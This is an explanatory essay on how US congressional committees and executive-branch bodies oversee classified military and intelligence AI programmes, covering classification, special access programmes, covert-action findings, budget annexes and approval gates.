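# How legislatures and interagency bodies oversee classified government AI development

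## What is classified government AI, and why is it hard to oversee?

Classified government AI is artificial intelligence that a state builds, buys or adapts for military or intelligence work and keeps wholly or, more often, partly secret. For example, a defence ministry may announce a tool that sorts drone footage and publish its price, but classify its error rate. Classified government AI is part of a larger category, national security AI, which also includes systems whose existence governments admit.

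People outside a classified government AI project have to check it. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the standing committees of Congress (permanent committees with a fixed remit, such as armed services or intelligence) and interagency bodies (groups of officials from several departments that review, coordinate or approve work inside the executive branch). Both have overseen secret aircraft, satellites and spies for decades. AI is harder for them to oversee, partly because of how agencies acquire it and partly because nobody fully understands how the models work.

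### Where secret AI comes from

An agency can build its own AI system by gathering data, hiring engineers or a contractor, and training a model on government computers. To an overseer, this looks much like any other weapons or intelligence programme, with a manager, a schedule and a budget line.

Adapting a commercial model is quicker. The agency takes a model that a company has already trained, often a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), installs it on a classified network and adjusts it with secret data or instructions. DefenseScoop reported in *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* that the US Department of Defense was hurrying to fit commercial models into battle management, threat analysis and supply logistics. The company chooses the training data and shapes the model's behaviour before the government gets the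 model, so a committee that reviews only the government's project misses most of the development.

A government may also pay a company, a university or a national laboratory for secret research without planning a finished product. Outsiders often cannot tell such research from a purchase. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". It explains publicly, in two sentences, that the money will speed up "disruptive capabilities" and that the details are available at a higher classification.

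All of these systems go through development, deployment and use, and it matters which of these stages an overseer can see. Development is making and testing a system, and deployment is releasing it to users on a working network. Use is what a particular person then does with it, as when an analyst asks for a summary of an intercepted call or a planner asks for a ranking of buildings to bomb. A missile is first fired in use years after its first test, and the firing is easy to notice. But a general-purpose model can go from drafting supply orders in March to helping choose targets in April without a new contract or budget line, and perhaps without new approval.

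### Classification, compartments and special access

The US classifies information by how much its release could harm national security. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the test for Top Secret is "exceptionally grave damage." People with the right clearance must also need the information for a task, a condition known as need-to-know. Agencies formalize this condition through compartments, in which they put a body of secrets, usually about an intelligence source or method, under a code word and keep a list of the people who may see it. People who are not on the list cannot see those secrets, even if they have a Top Secret clearance.

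A special access programme (SAP) is a classified programme with access limits stricter than its classification level alone requires. The government acknowledges some SAPs and denies the existence of others. The most restricted are waived SAPs, which the Pentagon reports only to the leaders of the defence committees.

Secrecy rules keep enemies from learning how to defeat a system. An enemy who learned which camouflage fools a recognition model, for example, would quickly start using it. But the same rules reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake, and they divide knowledge among them. The engineer who knows a model's weak points and the lawyer who judges its use may not be allowed to share what they know with each other.

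### Authorising a programme and paying for it

Congress normally governs defence programmes through two laws each year. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets up or continues programmes, attaches conditions and recommends funding levels, but does not provide the money. The appropriations committees write the act that lets the Department of Defense spend. A programme can therefore be legally authorised but have no money to spend. Secret programmes go through the same two laws, with their amounts and conditions set out in a classified annex, the secret part of a budget law or committee report.

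Some defence money comes through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The administration has used it to seek what budget law calls mandatory money, as distinct from the discretionary money in the annual appropriations acts. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does non-partisan research for Congress, the armed services committees respond to the reconciliation instructions, not the appropriators. CRS also notes that when Congress funded defence this way in 2025, it issued no committee report tying each provision to a budget line, though it typically does so for regular appropriations. Overseers therefore have less to check against when they later want to know whether the department spent the money as Congress intended.

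### Five powers an overseer may have

People who say that a secret programme has "oversight" may mean very different things, so it helps to split oversight into five powers.

| Power | What the holder can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn that a programme exists or that an official has made a decision | A notification, the duty to tell a committee of a decision, gives the committee no veto |
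| To approve | Agree or refuse at an approval gate, a point that the programme may not pass without consent | The approver may see nothing of what happens after the gate |
| To fund | Grant money, withhold it or attach conditions | Budgets move yearly, and software can change weekly |
| To monitor | Follow the work through test results, logs, incident reports and inspections | Finding a fault brings no right to order its repair |
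| To stop | Halt development, deployment or a particular use | Of little value to someone who cannot tell when to use it |

Few overseers have all five. A congressional committee can usually demand information and shape the budget, but it needs the support of both houses to stop a programme against the president's will. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can monitor a programme and report on it but cannot cancel it. Senior executive officials come closest to having all five, but they are often the people who wanted the programme.

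Legislators can use their control over funding to seek information they are already legally entitled to. In 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limiting funds for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone initiative, and for the defence secretary's travel until the department submitted reports that earlier laws had required.

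### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named the central difficulty the "double black box" in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is secrecy, which hides the programme from the public and most legislators. The inner box is the AI model, which turns inputs into outputs using a vast number of learned numerical settings, and even people with every clearance cannot fully trace why it gave a particular answer.

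*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes the difficulties overseers face. Government lawyers, who must judge whether an operation is legal, will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Contractors may misstate how reliable their systems are, or refuse to share data and code with the government. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether officials used AI tools to write a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also be reluctant to ask difficult questions because, as Deeks observes, both parties regard AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

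An invented case shows how the boxes work together. An army uses a model to pick out missile launchers in aerial video. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers, but it also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 2 per cent. The model is right about 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles, so an official can truthfully tell a committee that it is 98 per cent accurate. Yet about two in three of the 293 vehicles it flags are not launchers.

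If the error rates are secret, a legislator outside the programme cannot do that calculation. An analyst inside the programme who sees a flag on a milk lorry cannot find out which feature of the lorry triggered it. She cannot predict which other lorries might be wrongly flagged, or whether snow or fresh paint would make errors more likely. People already tend to defer to automated results, which Patel lists among the standard criticisms of AI, and an analyst who has no explanation to examine has even less basis for questioning the result.

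The case also shows a limit of the metaphor, because people can count a model's mistakes without understanding the model. Anyone with access to it and a set of correctly labelled footage could have found the 198 false alarms, though not explained them. In this example, the outer box, secrecy, hides most of what Congress cannot see, and it is the box a government can choose to open. Patel notes that Congress has already forced it open elsewhere, by requiring the executive to review for release the major rulings of the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. The inner box, the model's opacity, matters most when conditions change. An error count based on last year's footage may no longer hold, and without an explanation of the errors the army has a poor idea of where the model will fail next.

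Timing is also a problem. The government must already tell Congress about covert action (activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role) and about sending forces into hostilities. These duties depend on there being a distinct event to report. Deeks would extend such duties to AI. Patel doubts that they fit, because a system that supports battlefield command may run day and night, and Congress would have to decide which of its countless outputs count as events.

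### What the public knows about scale

The largest public figure is the Pentagon's April 2026 request to Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, about 3 per cent of a total defence request of $1.45 trillion. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, with regional computing centres in the United States and abroad and container-sized units for use in the field. The plan includes a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon intends to train models as well as run other people's. Officials describe the infrastructure as government-owned, though the request also covers some capabilities that contractors would own and operate.

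Other published figures overlap with this one in ways that are hard to work out. DefenseScoop and CRS both give $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal". That money would buy supercomputers and build data centres to the security standard of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a protected space where people may handle compartmented intelligence. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* identifies $4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure in the procurement budget. It also gives a broader total of $58.5 billion, which includes joint command and control, including the Maven Smart System, and it treats the $46 billion as a multi-year effort. None of these accounts reconciles the $29.5 billion with the $46 billion. Nobody can tell from the price of the computers which models will run on them, or for what purpose.

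By early December 2026 Congress had not provided the $46 billion. The Pentagon had requested all of it as mandatory funding in a $350 billion reconciliation bill. Its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said this kind of funding gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". Appropriators from the president's own party disliked the request. The House committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the department had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

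The bill then stalled. By two votes, the House adopted a budget resolution that allowed $60 billion for defence, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called passage of the full package an "open question" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

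Senate appropriators saved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular defence bill. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. If all the munitions money came from the reconciliation request, these items account for about $56 billion of the amount moved, leaving at most $13 billion for AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no transfer of AI infrastructure money, but a classified annex could include sums that public summaries omit.

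In the CRS table of committee action, the entries for the AI Arsenal are blank because the Pentagon made no discretionary request for it, not because the committees refused it. The committees were working through discretionary requests, so the AI Arsenal never went through the annual process that normally requires them to decide on each line item.

International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the year's twelve appropriations bills had become law by 30 November. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end. On 3 December, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate leaders were preparing a stopgap to keep the government open past 11 December. The full-year defence budget was still unsettled,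 and Democrats were due to take over Congress in January.

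## How does a legislature supervise a programme it may not discuss in public?

The Democrats due to take over Congress in January will have to oversee programmes they may not mention in public. Officials tell a small group of legislators about a secret programme, the legislators question them behind closed doors, and Congress sets the budget in documents that the public cannot read. The law rarely requires officials to get the legislators' consent, so a committee that objects must persuade the executive branch to drop its plan or try to cut the programme's funding.

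### Which committees cover what

US law treats military operations and intelligence work as separate activities, and Congress divides its committees in a similar way. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, 2021) describes the division, drawing partly on interviews with government lawyers and congressional staff. Each house has an armed services committee, which oversees the Pentagon and the operations it runs under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Each also has an intelligence committee, which oversees the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Those agencies work mostly under Title 50. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees deal with authorisations to use force and the reports presidents file when they send troops into hostilities.

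The appropriations committees cover both kinds of work. When a statute mentions the "defence committees", it means the armed services and appropriations committees together.

A classified AI system can easily be both an intelligence programme and a military one. The Pentagon runs several intelligence agencies of its own, and a model that maps foreign computer networks is as useful to a spy as to a military planner. Which committee hears about such a model depends largely on which agency owns it and what legal label the agency gives it.

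### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* make the president responsible for keeping the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Under the same provisions, agencies do not need the committees' approval to start an activity. Both rules were still in force in 2026.

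Agency heads have a parallel duty under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. They must report significant planned activities and significant failures in writing, giving the relevant facts and explaining why each activity or failure matters. They must also hand over any material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. A committee could use that power to obtain an AI system's test results, error logs and the legal advice on its use, but only if someone on the committee knows enough to ask for them.

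What agencies must report depends largely on what counts as "significant". The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, sets the standards for these written reports in consultation with the agencies that send them. A new spy satellite is plainly significant, but a model that engineers retrain every few weeks is harder to judge, because each update may seem too minor to report even if ten of them together change what the model can do.

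Agency heads must give this information with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. However, they may not cite classification as a reason to withhold information from the committees, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that publishes federal statutes. Officials can therefore argue about how much detail to give and when, but they have little legal room to hide a significant activity altogether.

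Congress has added firmer rules for controlled access programmes, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of SAPs. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency head may not create such a programme, or a new compartment within one, before notifying the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders of both houses. The Director of National Intelligence must then brief them on each programme at least twice a year. In December 2024 Congress also barred agencies from spending national intelligence funds on any programme or compartment created from then on until they have sent the notice.

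### Findings and the Gang of Eight

Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine in a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first and complete the finding within 48 hours. Otherwise a finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and it can never authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and state whether the government expects to use outsiders it does not control.

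The president normally reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The president may add other congressional leaders to the group. If the president gives no advance notice, the statute requires the president to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but it sets no specific deadline.

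Congress tightened the Gang of Eight exception in 2010. The president must now tell every member of the intelligence committees that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give them all access to the finding or state in writing why it should stay restricted. The statute doesn't limit how many times the restriction can be renewed, so a president who continues to give reasons can indefinitely prevent most committee members from reading the finding.

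The president must also report significant changes to an action already under way. In deciding what is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether a new step risks lives, costs a lot or needs wider authority for "research, development, or operations". If a model has been suggesting computer intrusions for officers to carry out, and the CIA now wants it to carry them out itself, the change could well need wider authority and therefore a new notice to Congress. But the president makes the judgement, and committee members who do not know how the model works are badly placed to dispute it.

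### Special access programmes and the 30-day wait

A different statute, *Special access programs* in the U.S. Code, governs the Pentagon's SAPs. Its wording had not changed as of August 2026. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees and then wait 30 days before it starts a SAP. Congress added this wait in 1990, three years after it first required reports on SAPs.

The statute describes two annual reports. One gives the total budget request for SAPs and, for each programme, a brief description, the main milestones, and past and estimated future costs. The other covers new programmes and gives the reason each one needs SAP status, along with any existing programme that has similar technology or a similar mission. This information is useful for overseeing a stealth aircraft, which costs billions and takes years to build, but a legislator could read both reports on an AI system without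 learning how often it makes mistakes, what data its engineers trained it on or how much it may do without a person's approval.

The two reports may no longer be compulsory. According to a note in the official edition of the U.S. Code, a law Congress passed in 2016 ended the annual reporting requirements from 31 December 2021. The statute still contains the old wording, so the duty can appear to be in force. The note does not affect the 30-day wait or the separate duty to tell the committees before declassifying part of a programme. The Pentagon may still send annual reports out of habit or under another law, but the wait is now the firmer protection.

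The defence secretary can also leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The secretary must decide this case by case and give the omitted information, with the reason for withholding it, to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee. This is the legal basis for waived SAPs. Under the statute, the defence committees are each chamber's armed services committee, appropriations committee and defence appropriations subcommittee, six in all, so at most twelve legislators receive the information.

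The waiver provision covers the contents of reports and does not mention the 30-day wait, which depends on notice to "the defense committees". Read strictly, the law therefore requires the Pentagon to tell the full committees that a new programme exists, even if only their leaders may learn what it does. The Pentagon reports waived SAPs only to the leaders, which suggests that it reads the law more loosely and treats notice to the leaders as notice to the committees.

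The Pentagon uses the label "alternative compensatory control measures" for work that needs extra protection but is not a SAP. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* reproduces the rules, which closely follow the SAP statute but add an emergency exception. If waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, the defence secretary may start a programme immediately and notify the committees within ten days. The rules also bar the secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting the defence committees off from any classified programme within their jurisdiction, whatever its label.

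### Notice of military cyber operations

The rules above mostly concern programmes, but the U.S. Code also requires notice of some individual military cyber operations. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation".

An operation counts only if the US armed forces carry it out and intend it to have a "cyber effect" on a foreign terrorist organisation or on a country that the United States is not openly fighting. It must also carry at least a medium risk of a bad result, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the secretary chooses to include it anyway. Covert actions are exempt because the president reports them to the intelligence committees instead.

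A neighbouring provision requires the secretary to send the committees, every quarter, the combined results of reviews of whether cyber weapons are legal under international law. The secretary must also report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. A model that only plans operations would probably not count as a weapon, since an officer uses other software to carry out the plan. In that case, neither provision would oblige the Pentagon to tell the committees that a model had chosen the target.

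Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that the 48-hour rule would not change the oversight of some preparatory operations, in which the military enters a foreign network before a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, but it still requires an intended cyber effect. A team that only gains access to a network could argue that it intended no such effect. The committees would then have to wait for their quarterly briefing on military cyber activity.

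Congress has also classed clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which the legal definition of covert action excludes (U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*). If the CIA disables a foreign network and hides the US role, the president must sign a finding and normally tell the intelligence committees beforehand. Military hackers can do the same thing without a finding as part of an approved operation plan, and the defence committees may not hear about it until two days afterwards.

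### The classified annex and control of money

A committee that has only received a notice can ask questions and complain, but one that writes the budget can also set spending limits, which an agency cannot lawfully ignore.

For intelligence agencies, the limits are in a secret document attached to a public law. U.S. Congress (2025) included the intelligence authorisation for fiscal year 2026 in the annual defence act. Section 6102, which is public, refers to a classified schedule that contains the amounts. In its explanatory statement, Congress declared that the schedule "has the status of law" and told the executive branch to comply with all the directions in the two intelligence committees' reports on the bill.

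The schedule has force because, under another U.S. statute, an intelligence agency may generally spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress has specifically authorised money for it. The agency may not spend anything on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. No agency may spend money on a covert action before the president has issued a finding.

Suppose an agency requests $80 million for a model that plans cyber operations. The intelligence committees could authorise $50 million and withhold $30 million until an independent team has tested the model. They could do this in a classified document without revealing that the model exists. The agency would then have a strong reason to arrange the test, which a letter asking for one would not give it. If Congress denied all $80 million, the agency would have to stop.

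The schedule, however, takes effect only when both houses pass the act and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Most legislators who vote for the act have not attended the hearings behind it, so committee members have a lot of influence over the details but little chance of rallying colleagues if the president resists. Directions in a committee report are usually weaker than the schedule, because Congress does not enact the report. Agencies still have good reason to follow them, since they will need money from the same committees next year.

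Agencies can also get around the limits legally. The CIA's director can draw on a contingency reserve after notifying the committees. An agency can move money that Congress authorised for one activity to a more urgent one, also with notice to the committees. Reconciliation money may come with no committee directions. An agency that already pays for a general-purpose model may need no new money to use it for sensitive work.

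### Why informed legislators may still know too little

Secrecy limits the help that legislators can get from their staff. Members of Congress may see classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances, and an agency may admit only a few of them to a compartmented programme. Members have many other duties, so they depend on staff to read documents and notice what is missing. According to Hathaway and colleagues, crucial information about some activities often reaches only a small group of members and staff.

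Supervision is harder still in the most restricted briefings. Members of the Gang of Eight often hear about a covert action without staff present, and they may not keep notes or discuss it with colleagues. These restrictions come from custom. The statute on findings limits only who may see the finding.

These restrictions matter more for AI than for many older technologies. A senator who hears that a secret aircraft costs twice its original budget can see the problem without an engineer's help. If she hears an accuracy figure like the one in the missile-launcher example, she needs to know to ask about false alarms. An outside statistician could quickly tell her that, but she is not allowed to describe the programme to one. She can ask a general question about accuracy rates, at the risk of hinting at what she knows, or she can rely on experts whom the agency has cleared, many of whom work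 on the programme.

### Many committees, each with part of the picture

Hathaway and colleagues argue that Congress's main trouble is that officials send plenty of information to committees that do not share it with each other. Their leading example is Niger, where fighters ambushed American and Nigerien soldiers in October 2017 and killed four Americans. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had known very little about the US presence there. Yet officials had already briefed various committees on different parts of the military and covert activity in Niger. The article argues that no committee was in a position to put the parts together.

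Much of this explanation comes from a former congressional staff member who worked from public reports, not from the secret notices themselves, so it is better read as an informed reconstruction than as proof. The staff member says the Pentagon probably sent Congress each Niger programme as a separate package, which would put some of the blame on the executive branch. Hathaway and colleagues still hold Congress mainly responsible, because its own rules and rivalries keep it from reviewing the packages together.

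The researchers trace the problem partly to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress regards as a law it must pass. Over the previous decade, the armed services committees had used the act to require more reports on drone strikes, special forces and cyber operations, many of which went to the committees themselves. This filled gaps in oversight but also further isolated committees from one another. The intelligence committees guard their own material just as closely. A former counsel to two committees told the researchers that the intelligence committees do not regularly let other members see their most sensitive information.

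The foreign affairs committees have lost the most oversight power. Their main tool is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to report to Congress after sending forces into "hostilities" and to withdraw them within about two months unless Congress approves. Presidents have read "hostilities" narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the word did not cover its bombing campaign in Libya. Cyber operations alone have not qualified as hostilities either. A committee considering a war may therefore not know that the CIA or the Pentagon has a secret way to achieve the same aim at less risk.

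One popular remedy is to give a subject to a single committee. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an official US commission on cyber policy, proposed this for cybersecurity. Hathaway and colleagues object that the committees responsible for wars, spies and foreign relations would then hear even less about cyber operations. The same objection applies to a single committee for national security AI, whose members might understand the models well but know little about the operations in which officers use them.

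The researchers would rather connect the existing committees. They propose that more members sit on several committees at once, that officials brief committees jointly when a subject crosses boundaries, and that members be allowed to share classified information with other members in limited cases. They would also create a congressional version of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates departments. Letting members share classified information makes a leak more likely, because more people see it. Joint briefings seem easier to defend when the committees already hold related secrets, because the briefings mainly let members compare what they have heard.

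### One model, five legal routes

What Congress learns about a classified model depends on the legal route used. The rows below show this for a hypothetical model that plans cyber operations and works the same way in every row. The model analyses maps of foreign computer networks and suggests a sequence of steps for breaking into them. An officer reads each plan and decides whether to carry it out.

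| Route | Who in Congress hears | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees; also the appropriations committees and party leaders if the agency creates a controlled access programme | Before the start if the activity is "significant"; always before a new controlled access programme | Demand documents and the legal basis; limit or deny money |
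| SAP | The armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | At least 30 days before the start | Question officials during the wait; limit money or add conditions in the next annual laws |
| Waived SAP | The chairs and ranking members of those committees and of the defence subcommittees, at most twelve people | Before the start, if the Pentagon treats notice to the leaders as enough for the 30-day rule | Object in private; seek limits in the classified annex, with little chance to explain them to colleagues |
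| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Usually before the start; otherwise "in a timely fashion" afterwards | Question the finding; demand records, if on the full committee's list; seek to deny further money |
| Commercial software purchase | No particular committee, under the general statutes above | No fixed time; the cost may appear in a software budget | Ask questions, hold hearings or attach conditions, if somebody notices the purchase |

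If the model were used for an ordinary intelligence activity, such as helping an agency collect foreign emails, its managers would have to decide whether it was significant enough for a written report. If they decided it was not, the committees could still learn of it from a routine briefing or the budget, and could then demand the records.

If the Pentagon made the model a SAP, the committees would certainly get notice before the programme began, but there might be no model to test yet. Staff could ask about the planned cost and purpose, but officials could not yet say how often the model would pick the wrong network. After the 30 days, the SAP statute would not require the Pentagon to report test results to the committees before giving the model to officers. The committees would have to require that themselves, most effectively by withholding part of the money. With a waived SAP, only their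 leaders would know enough to propose it.

In a covert action, the presidential finding would concern the operation, not the software. The president could lawfully report a plan to disable a hostile group's servers without mentioning that an AI model had designed the plan. The intelligence committees could request the details, but members would first need some reason to suspect that AI was involved.

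A commercial purchase might attract the least attention. The agency would buy a licence for a general model, perhaps to write reports, and an officer might later use it to plan an intrusion. None of the general statutes above requires the agency to report the purchase or the new use in itself, though an intelligence agency would still have to report a significant use. Congress has begun to pass laws specifically about AI, including provisions of the 2026 defence act described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Under the older rules, the first notice the defence committees receive might be a 48-hour notice about an operation, which might not mention the model.

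Officials in the executive branch usually choose among these routes before any legislator hears of the project. If an intelligence agency later wants to move a capability out of a controlled access programme, for instance into a Pentagon SAP, the U.S. Code requires it to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders first. Advance notice is not required in an urgent counterintelligence case or when a reorganisation would otherwise interrupt access. The rule covers only work that began inside a controlled access programme, so it would not apply to a commercial model that an agency bought for office work and later used to plan attacks.

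## How do bodies inside the executive approve and pace secret work?

Officials who want to start a secret project usually need permission from others in the executive branch, often before Congress hears of it. They may need permission only once, but under staged escalation they must pass a new approval gate before each larger or riskier step. The US government has used approval gates for decades to control covert action, special access programmes, nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered spacecraft. Its published documents on all four show who can refuse a project and how a project can avoid review.

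### Covert action review since 1947

The National Security Council (NSC) first told the CIA to run covert operations in December 1947, without setting a formal procedure for approving them. From 1948, a panel with members from the State and Defense departments reviewed proposals but could not block them. The CIA's director approved 81 projects on his own authority between 1949 and 1952, according to *The President's Office*, a chapter of the Senate Church Committee's 1976 report on the intelligence agencies. Before 1954, only the director and the president could order, approve or curtail an operation, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*.

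President Eisenhower's 1955 directive NSC 5412/2 gave the power to approve covert programs to representatives of the president and of the secretaries of state and defence, who became known as the 5412 Special Group. According to the *Paper Prepared by the Central Intelligence Agency*, the group was to review "all major covert programs" in advance. It was renamed the 303 Committee in 1964, after a book revealed its old name, and the 40 Committee in 1970. By then its members were the president's national security adviser, the CIA director, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one senior official each from State and Defense.

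The CIA sent the committee a memorandum on each proposal's aim, cost, risks and alternatives, and on what might happen if the operation became public. The committee could approve, change or reject the proposal. Approval for continuing work, such as a subsidy to a foreign political group, normally lasted a year or less. The committee refused some proposals. It also sometimes ordered operations that the CIA's director opposed, according to a 1967 CIA memorandum that the Church Committee quoted.

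But the CIA's director decided which proposals the committee saw. Until 1963 the criteria were "somewhat cloudy", according to another CIA memorandum. Under later rules the director considered mainly political sensitivity, but also cost. A project counted as large if it cost more than $25,000, though this guideline became less clear over time. The CIA could approve small projects itself if it judged them politically safe.

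The Church Committee found that the 40 Committee and its predecessors had individually considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand covert action projects since 1961. An earlier CIA check of 550 projects found that the Special Group had separately approved 86 of them, or about 16 per cent, during the first eleven months of 1962.

The CIA's 1972 covert action manual put the share of projects that the committee reviewed individually at about a quarter. It explained that the agency might open a separate project for each of its media contacts, while the committee reviewed the whole propaganda programme that used them. The 14 per cent figure therefore shows that the CIA usually decided for itself whether a project fitted an earlier approval or was too minor to need one, not that 86 per cent of covert activity lacked policy approval.

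Some of the low-risk projects that the CIA could approve internally, such as recruiting an agent, turned out to matter a great deal. The CIA recruited an agent, code-named QJ/WIN, to find people in Europe with criminal connections, and later considered using him in ZR/RIFLE, a standby capability for assassinations. In its separate report on assassination plots, the Church Committee found that a CIA officer's work on such a capability fell outside the Special Group's review, even though he answered to a related group on other matters. The Special Group reviewed operations, and the officer was only developing the means to carry them out.

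Some work also bypassed the committee because of how it was labeled. If the CIA paid a foreign politician for information, the payment counted as espionage and did not need the committee's approval, even if it helped his party as much as a subsidy would have.

Presidents could bypass the committee too. In 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile, and the plan never went to the 40 Committee. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describes the committee as the ultimate authority on covert operations unless a president became personally involved. A committee that works for the president is useful mainly for stopping agencies from doing what the president does not want.

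The committee's reviews also became less thorough. Members met in person about major new operations, including nine times about Angola in 1975, but they settled most routine business by telephone. The Church Committee called the annual reviews "little more than pro forma exercises". Some operations lasted 20 to 25 years.

The budget office provided a second check. The CIA had agreed not to spend from its contingency reserve without the office's approval, and budget officials often cut the amounts the agency requested. But they had no seat on the 40 Committee, so they usually saw a request after the policy decision. The CIA could also move money within its regular budget without asking them.

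In 1974 Congress required the president to certify each covert action personally, which made it much harder for a president to deny knowing about one. In 1976 President Ford replaced the 40 Committee with a group that advised him and left the decision to him. The NSC does similar work today. Under Executive Order 12333, as President George W. Bush amended it in 2008, it sends the president a recommendation on every proposed covert action, including any dissents, and periodically reviews covert actions already under way. The president then decides whether to sign a finding. Outsiders cannot calculate a modern equivalent of the 14 per cent figure because the government does not publish the number of operations or how it divides them into projects.

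### The Pentagon's SAP Oversight Committee

To get Pentagon approval for a special access program (SAP), officials must show only that a piece of information needs the extra secrecy, not that the weapon or software behind it works or would be wise to use.

The deputy defence secretary chairs the SAP Oversight Committee, which has existed since at least 2010, when a directive included it (Department of Defense, 2010). Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), all the other members come from the Pentagon and the armed forces, including the under secretaries, the general counsel and the services' vice chiefs. The committee therefore lacks the main advantage of an interagency body, which is that officials from another department can object. Below the committee, a Senior Review Group resolves disagreements and a Senior Working Group examines proposals.

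The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) explains how a new secret gets special access program (SAP) protection. Suppose the Air Force discovers a paint pattern that makes enemy recognition software mistake a bomber for an airliner.

1. The Air Force asks the Pentagon's SAP Central Office to open a temporary project for the secret.
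2. Within 45 days it submits a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary classification is not enough and set criteria for ending the special protection.
3. The working group decides whether the secret belongs in an existing SAP. If the secret is "new and novel" and needs a SAP of its own, the deputy secretary must approve it.
4. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the office moves the project into a category for termination, unless the Air Force has obtained a waiver.

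The 210-day limit prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent unnoticed. After approval, the oversight committee reviews each SAP every year to decide whether it still needs special protection. It also reviews whether each waived SAP should stay waived. An older Department of Defense regulation also required yearly audits and continuing legal review.

The easiest way to get secret work approved is to add it to an existing SAP. Under the 2024 instruction, officials are to do this where they can, and new top-level programmes are expected to be rare. An addition "does not necessarily constitute a scope change" that needs the deputy secretary's approval, so the head of the SAP Central Office may approve it if the working group agrees. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about changes to the protected information, but the instruction states the 30-day wait only for new "umbrellas",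 the broadest category of SAP. Officials could therefore add an AI model that plans network intrusions to a SAP that already protects hacking tools, without a decision by the deputy secretary, provided the working group did not consider the model novel.

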